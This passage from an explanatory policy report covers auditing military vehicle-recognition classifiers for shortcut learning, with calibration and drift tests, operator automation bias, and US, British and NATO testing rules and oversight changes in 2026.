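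Some rare objects also need their own limit. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a representative test of 1,000 vehicles will contain about two, and the classifier could get both wrong with almost no effect on its false-alarm rate. The Department of Defense notes that for a system that has to work in rare but important cases, test data that match the usual conditions aren't enough and may even be counterproductive.

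### Checking the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence figure with each answer, and developers often use it to decide when the software should answer "unknown". A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, the auditor groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

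| Average confidence | Familiar ground: answers | Familiar ground: right | New ground: answers | New ground: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62% | 60 | 45% |
| 80% | 200 | 79% | 140 | 55% |
| 95% | 700 | 95% | 300 | 60% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

It is 0.4 points on familiar ground and 29.8 on new ground. If the software answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is below 90%, 5% of the remaining answers on familiar ground are wrong, which may be acceptable. On new ground, 40% are wrong, and the rule raises accuracy only from 57% to 60%.

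Shortcuts can easily produce confident errors, because the misleading cue may be perfectly clear in the image. A network that uses grass to recognise tanks can label a truck on bright green grass as a tank with high confidence. The Air Force's experimental program was also overconfident, whether or not a shortcut was the cause. Major General Simpson told Defense One that the program's low accuracy was less worrying than its being "confidently wrong".

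Calibration also depends on how common the targets are. In the earlier example without the shortcut, 98% of alerts are correct in a balanced test, so a well-calibrated classifier would report an average confidence of about 98% for them. In an area where one vehicle in 100 is military, only 32% of alerts with that confidence are correct. The software therefore has to adjust its confidence for the area or not show it.

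### When the tests disagree

Suppose the attribution maps highlight the vehicle, but the classifier does much worse on a conflict set. Averaging the two results into a single score would be a mistake, because the conflict set is much stronger evidence. It tests how the classifier's answers change when the ground changes, whereas some attribution maps look much the same whether or not the classifier uses a shortcut.

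An auditor who has tried both tests on classifiers with planted shortcuts can estimate how much each result should change the odds of a shortcut. Suppose the maps looked clean for 60% of the classifiers with a shortcut and 80% of those without. A clean map then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Suppose also that 90% of the classifiers with a shortcut failed the conflict set, as did 5% of those without. Failing then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18. If the auditor initially thought a shortcut was as likely as not, and the two tests err independently, a clean map and a failed conflict set together bring the odds to 0.75 × 18 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

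In the opposite case, the map highlights the ground but the classifier passes the conflict set. The same figures give a 17% chance of a shortcut. That doesn't justify rejecting the classifier, but it is worth running a further test with the highlighted region hidden or replaced.

A conflict set can give a false result too. If a crew photographed the tanks in the farmyard at dusk and everything else at noon, the light could explain the errors. The auditor should check for such differences before attributing the failure to a shortcut, but shouldn't dismiss the failure just because the maps look good.

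Some disagreements between controlled tests have a likely explanation. If a classifier fails when black pixels replace the ground but passes when other real ground replaces it, the black fill probably caused the failure. If it passes the background swap but fails a conflict set photographed at real sites, it may be using something that the swap left in place, such as mud on the hull or the direction of the light. If a network trained only on backgrounds scores well but the classifier passes every swap, the auditor should repeat the swaps after every retraining, because the data contains a shortcut that the next version may use.

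The Department of Defense says that extending test results to other conditions depends on assessing whether the system makes its decisions for the right reasons. A classifier that passes in every tested place but fails a controlled swap should therefore be accepted only for use in those places, if at all.

### Four possible decisions

A classifier that meets every criterion is accepted, but only for the sensors, angles, types of ground, seasons and vehicle types in the test. If the test included no snow, the acceptance does not cover use in snow.

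**Restriction** suits a classifier that failed in conditions the user can recognise and avoid. Maven's reported drop in accuracy on snowy days, for example, would be a reason to switch off its labels in snow. A restriction works best when software can enforce it. A program can read the depression angle from the radar's records and block the classifier's output at restricted angles, whereas "do not use on wet ground" requires a busy operator to notice that the ground is wet. A restriction can also limit the classifier to broader labels, such as "tank" instead of "T-72", or to suggesting where an analyst should look without ever naming a target.

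**Retraining and a second audit** are appropriate when the classifier failed but the cause is clear and the developer can get the images needed to correct it. The old version stays out of use in the meantime.

Rejection is the right decision if nobody can predict where the classifier will fail, or if its failures affect civilians in ordinary conditions. A shortcut based on farmyards, for example, would be hard to manage by restricting where the classifier is used, because an army can't fight in most countryside without passing farms.

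### How retraining can hide a shortcut

A developer who knows that a classifier failed a background swap can train it on images with swapped backgrounds. This often helps, but swapped images contain seams, so the network could learn to ignore the ground only when there is a seam around the vehicle and keep using the ground in ordinary images. It would then fail in the field despite passing the swap test.

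The network may also replace one shortcut with another. If the developer balances grass and sand across the classes, the network may start using the direction of the light or the noise of a particular sensor. The classifier would then do better on the background test but still not rely on the vehicle.

The audit of a retrained classifier should use new images from a held-back site and at least one kind of test that the developer didn't train against. If the developer retrained it on swapped images, a conflict set of unedited photographs is a good choice. The auditor should also repeat the tests that the old version passed, because retraining can worsen performance on classes that were previously fine.

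Repeated attempts make it more likely that a classifier will pass by chance, even if each test uses fresh images. A classifier whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test at the 95% confidence level. If a developer submits ten such versions for independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The criteria should limit the number of attempts or require higher confidence at each one.

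### What to monitor in service

A classifier that passed its audit can become unreliable without anyone changing it. The Department of Defense calls this drift and attributes it to new missions, changes in the world, and opponents who adapt. The usual way to detect it is to compare recent images with the test images. For a radar classifier, the user could track clutter brightness, depression angles, the share of each label, the share of "unknown" answers, and average confidence.

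A change in these figures is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. The share of "tank" labels may double because the classifier has begun to mislabel tractors as tanks or because an armoured division has arrived. The classifier may also have developed a fault even if the figures stay the same, since new errors can cancel each other out.

The user also needs to check some answers against independent evidence, such as a closer photograph. Suppose the accepted false-alarm rate is 2%, and each week an analyst checks the classifier's answers for 50 randomly chosen vehicles known to be civilian. The user suspends the classifier and investigates if it has labelled four or more of them military. If the true rate is still 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 2% of weeks. If a farmyard shortcut has raised the rate to 10%, the check has a 75% chance of catching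 it in any given week.

The checks must include vehicles that the classifier labelled civilian or "unknown", because otherwise nobody will discover the military vehicles it missed. Evidence of what a vehicle really was is hard to get in war, and an attack may destroy it. The Department of Defense notes that detecting drift may also require recording equipment that no single mission needs. Developers therefore have to plan for this equipment when they design the system.

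Monitoring also depends on people who investigate errors after a strike. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. With so few investigators, a classifier could make the same mistake many times before anyone noticed the pattern.

### Whether numerical limits give false precision

Critics can fairly object that a false-alarm limit such as 2% looks more scientific than it is. Nobody can derive it from the laws of war, and a classifier with 1.9% false alarms is hardly safer than one with 2.1%. Confidence bounds make the limit look more rigorous, but they account only for chance in which images were sampled for the test. If the next war is in a country unlike any test site, the true error rate could be far outside those bounds.

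Without a written limit on false alarms, somebody still has to decide how many are too many, usually after seeing the result and under pressure to field the system. A written limit at least lets others see and criticise that judgement in advance. The report should give the raw counts and show whether the decision would change if the limit were halved or doubled. A commander may still have good reasons to override a narrow failure, but should sign a written explanation. If evidence from other countries is lacking, it is best to restrict where the classifier may be used, because adjusting the bound cannot supply that evidence.

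### Whether the operator will catch the errors

A more common argument for leniency is that a person checks the classifier's answer before anyone fires. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. This precaution is sensible, but its value depends on how often operators reject wrong answers. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead them to accept those answers.

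The most relevant experiment is encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were compared with 702 civilians of similar age and education, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who had taken part in the same experiment for Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

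These figures probably understate the problem for a radar classifier. The participants answered before seeing the advice, whereas an operator may see the label first. The analysis also covered only the easier rounds, in which people could verify the answer from the picture. Few people can do that with a SAR chip. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

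The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) as when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). That is reasonable if the description is accurate. But if a classifier passed its tests by using a shortcut, the same habit would lead well-trained operators to trust it when they shouldn't.

Medical experiments with professional readers have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience seems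 to have protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change it among very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 readings.

Showing operators a heat map may not keep them from being misled by the classifier's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays saw heat maps and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students.

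People can also trust a system too little. In the aircraft experiment, participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed, though some may have done so because they were confident in their own answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake is especially relevant to shortcuts. If a classifier relies on a muddy field that the operator can also see, the operator may treat its prediction as separate evidence and so count the field twice.

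In military accidents, operators have both accepted wrong identifications from automated systems and acted contrary to correct ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes friendly-fire incidents in 2003 in which US Army Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these, the software left the decision to a person, who confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. In 1988, the AEGIS system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

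An auditor can therefore credit operator review only with the benefit shown in a test. Suppose operators judge 80% of alerts correctly, whether the alert is right or wrong. In the farmyard shortcut example, they would reduce the 99 false alerts to about 20, but they would also reject about 2 of the 9.5 correct ones, and only 28% of the alerts they approved would be correct. Even this estimate assumes that the operators' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

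To measure the real figure, the auditor should give operators the conflict set with the classifier's actual labels, at a realistic pace and after several hours of work. Half the operators should record their own identification before seeing the label, to test whether this helps. The auditor should count the wrong labels operators accept separately from the correct labels they reject. Vehicles the classifier misses need a separate test, because an operator who reviews only alerts will never see them.

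## What military rules require and who carries out the tests

US military rules require several parts of a shortcut audit, but none appears to require a complete one. How strictly a programme must follow a rule depends on where the rule comes from. Only Congress can change statutes. Directives, instructions and manuals are Department of Defense policy, which staff must follow but leaders can rewrite or waive. Guidebooks are advice. Programmes are generally free to ignore them, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

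### What the test manual requires

The policy closest to a shortcut audit is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, in which the government tests a system in realistic conditions before full production. It focuses on supervised learning, the method of training on labelled examples that produces vehicle classifiers.

The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune its settings with the second. The third is an ordinary test set that developers and testers share, and it may come from the same collection as the training data. The fourth is an independent test set, which testers must keep from the developers. It must share no examples with the other sets and must include out-of-distribution samples to show how the model performs in new conditions.

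This is the strongest support in US policy for testing a classifier in new conditions, but a weak test set could still satisfy it. Near-duplicates of the training images would count as different examples, and images from a new country could still show every tank on grass.

The independent set must also allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". This phrase refers to bad inputs, such as a corrupted image, so it is not evidence that testers looked for spurious features, though a contractor might cite it that way. A classifier could handle every corrupted image correctly and still call every truck on grass a tank.

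Another passage in the manual is more useful to an auditor. It gives examples of how to judge whether a test is adequate, and one is to measure which "feature interactions" are present in or absent from the data, compared with the place where the system will be used. A tank in a farmyard is a feature interaction because it pairs a vehicle type with a kind of ground. If the test set has no such images, an auditor can cite this passage when asking for some, although a programme could choose a different measure.

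Testers must also evaluate interpretability, which the manual defines as the degree to which people can interpret the model's decisions. The manual doesn't specify a method or a pass mark, so a programme might try to meet the requirement with heat maps, including the kind that look much the same when the network's weights are random.

The manual covers access better. It requires programme managers to ensure that testers can get the training data, its records and the model's technical specifications. Testers also work with the managers on contract terms for obtaining the trained weights. Without these terms, the auditor may be limited to tests that need only the classifier's outputs.

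| Step of the audit | What the manual provides | What the auditor has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the permitted cues | A model card describing intended use and limits | A list of permitted and forbidden cues |
| Checking the data | A data card, and access to the training data and records | Counts of each class by site, date and vehicle, and a search for near-duplicates |
| Altering the images | Combinatorial and random-input testing, as examples of methods | Region ablation and background swaps |
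| Reading attribution maps | An evaluation of interpretability | Checks with random weights and planted shortcuts |
| Testing in new conditions | An independent test set with out-of-distribution samples | Separation by vehicle, flight and site, and a conflict set |
| Monitoring in service | A monitoring plan and timely detection of changes in the data | Comparison of some answers with independent evidence |

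The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Its rules would therefore not cover the chatbots that Vals tested on satellite pictures, even if a unit used one for the same job as a classifier.

### The guidebook and the public test tools

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which contractors and the government do while the design can still change. According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, can alter with small changes in the input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. The models also have vast numbers of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning. Testers therefore can't easily generalise from the conditions they tested to others.

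Shortcuts make this problem worse for ordinary experimental designs. Testers usually choose a few levels of each factor and assume that performance changes smoothly in between. If a classifier scores 92% at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 88% at 45, they expect about 90% at 30. That is reasonable if performance depends on the angle. But if every test was run on the same range and the classifier relies on the ground there, it might score 50% at 30 degrees somewhere else. The design makes the classifier look more predictable than it is, because the testers never varied the factor it relies on.

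The guidebook also has a section on visibility into machine-learning models and recommends involving testers from the beginning of development. Early involvement is important for preventing shortcuts because a tester who sees the collection plan can ask the crew to rotate the vehicles between parking places, which is much cheaper than sending everyone back to the range a year later.

Free software from a Pentagon programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), automates some of the work. One of its tools, DataEval, searches for near-duplicate images and measures how strongly recorded conditions correlate with the class labels. Another, XAITK, makes attribution maps by hiding parts of an image, so it can test a classifier without access to its internals. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters images to imitate the effects of changes in the camera or the viewing conditions,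 such as blur and noise.

These tools cover the data check, the maps and some of the image changes. NRTK's sensor models are for cameras, so an auditor of a radar classifier would need other software to simulate a new depression angle. Auditors still have to decide which cues are permitted and arrange to have real vehicles placed on unfamiliar terrain.

### What changed in 2026

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*) and last updated it in 2023. The 2023 version requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and new tests after the system changes. It covers weapon systems, so a classifier that only labels pictures for analysts may fall outside it. The boundary is unclear because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions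 Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an updated directive to fix this problem.

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes as a measure to speed up the adoption of AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update was due within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that. There appears to be no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known. It is unclear whether its test requirements will survive. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the possible changes don't worry him much, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

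The test manual is easier to set aside than a statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy provided for a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive the legal requirement that the Pentagon's operational test office approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. The independent test set, the evaluation of interpretability and the monitoring plan come from department policy, so the board appears able to waive them. A classifier is often a small software project rather than a major programme, so the statute may not protect its tests at all.

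NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. Now, a person starts the action. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, an operator will have less opportunity to catch a wrong label, and the classifier will need stricter limits before anyone uses it.

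### Who carries out the tests

Contractors and the government share developmental testing. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organisation for operational testing, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them from outside the services. Outside oversight matters for finding shortcuts because a service that urgently wants a classifier has little reason to look for conditions in which it fails.

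In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and drop any work that the law doesn't require. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5. The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there are now about 3.8 programmes per post, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

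Some of the remaining staff oversee programmes outside their expertise, and troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A shortcut is the kind of shortfall an overstretched reviewer would miss, because the test report would show high accuracy. To catch it, the reviewer would have to notice, for example, that all the truck images came from one range.

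DOT&E staff also told GAO that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some operational tests. GAO doesn't report that any service has done so. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that DOT&E had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected its testing.

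A separate office that promotes the department's principles for responsible AI is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 uses of AI across the department, and automatic target recognition is among those GAO examined.

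GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

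A dedicated organisation may soon test the US military's autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. One existing task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment for autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Only the Senate version has that provision, and by early December support for the new command looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

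Putting testing and deployment under one command helps testers learn from operators what kinds of terrain and weather the classifier will encounter. But it also makes the same commander responsible for using the weapon and for finding reasons not to use it. An auditor inside such a command should at least have a test set that the commander's developers can't see and the right to report a failure to someone outside the command.

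### Legal weapons reviews, Britain and NATO

International law can also create a duty to test. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

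The article doesn't specify any tests, yet the review depends on them. To judge whether a weapon that selects its own targets can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, a lawyer needs evidence of how it performs where the army will use it. The words "some or all circumstances" are a good reason to give the lawyer results for each type of terrain as well as an average. A classifier with a farmyard shortcut might be lawful to use in an empty desert and unlawful in farmland, and an average would hide the difference.

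Weapons reviews are hard to apply to software. States may disagree about whether a classifier that only advises an analyst is a weapon or part of one. Developers also retrain classifiers often, and each new version may have lost one shortcut and gained another. It would be sensible to repeat the review whenever retraining changes the results of the shortcut audit, not only when the hardware changes.

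Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to AI across British defence and put into practice ethical principles that include understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for compliance. The British rules are less specific than the US manual about test data but more specific about who is accountable for the result. An auditor could use both, because a withheld test set is of little use if nobody has to act on a failure.

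NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, are broader. They call for AI applications to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their life. Defining the uses supports the written statement of purpose that begins an audit. The principles also include explainability and bias mitigation. Each ally develops and tests its own systems, so the principles are more a common aim than a test procedure.

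The word "bias" in these documents could cover shortcuts, though readers may take it to mean only prejudice against groups of people. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's August 2025 report on bias in military AI links bias to the legal duties to distinguish civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A classifier that mistakes tractors on muddy ground for military vehicles is biased against farmers in this sense, even if nobody on the project considered farmers.

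### Fielding quickly or testing first

Delay can also lead to deaths. A unit under drone attack may be safer with a classifier that makes some mistakes than with no classifier. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. Officials should complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

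There is also a technical argument for speed. Images from actual use are the best evidence of the conditions a classifier will meet, and an opponent can change tactics before testers can arrange a range test. The Pentagon's traditional pace is also hard to defend given its record. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. It recommends quick, repeated rounds of testing, with testers involved from the start, and notes that people often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans.

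In a letter about Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that hastily fielded systems could cause friendly-fire incidents, that foreign adversaries could manipulate the systems to trigger incidents deliberately, and that allies might then restrict US access to bases and airspace. A shortcut known to an adversary would make such manipulation easier.

Good testing can also speed up adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that effective testing helps ensure that systems work as intended and that operators understand the systems' strengths and limits. Troops who see a classifier label a farm lorry as a tank may stop using it even where it works well.

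A classifier in use can be corrected only if someone notices its errors. Errors are easier to notice with counter-drone weapons, because a missed drone soon becomes obvious, though a false alarm over a village may not. They are much harder to notice with vehicles, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was. The argument for fielding a classifier first and correcting it later is therefore much weaker if it identifies targets among civilians than if it suggests where an analyst should look.

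Much of a shortcut audit is also fast. Counting the records, searching for near-duplicates and swapping backgrounds all use existing images, and a small team with access to the data could probably do them in days or weeks. Collecting a conflict set with real vehicles is the slow part. A programme short of time could run the quick tests first, accept the classifier only for the terrain where it passed, and collect the conflict set while analysts use the classifier under that restriction.

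Under the counter-drone memorandum, officials are to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids a lot of wasted work on batteries and radios, but it would be risky for classifiers in general, because one that passed in Arizona may fail in a Baltic forest with the same software and the same enemy drone. For a classifier, a new kind of background or a retrained network should count as a material change.

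### What is not public

There appears to be no public record of any armed force fully auditing a fielded targeting classifier for shortcut learning, though such audits may have been done without being disclosed. In 2023 the Pentagon told reporters it couldn't comment on reviews of particular weapons under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). States also seldom publish their legal weapons reviews, and the revised US targeting doctrine is unclassified but has not been published.

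Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because opponents could exploit a published weakness. But an army could publish its list of audit steps, its limit for false alarms and the number of vehicles in its tests without helping an enemy much.

Legislators could also see results that the public can't. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July. If the provision becomes law, congressional staff could ask for the results on each kind of ground and the number of civilian vehicles in the test. However, the requirement might not cover a classifier that only advises analysts.
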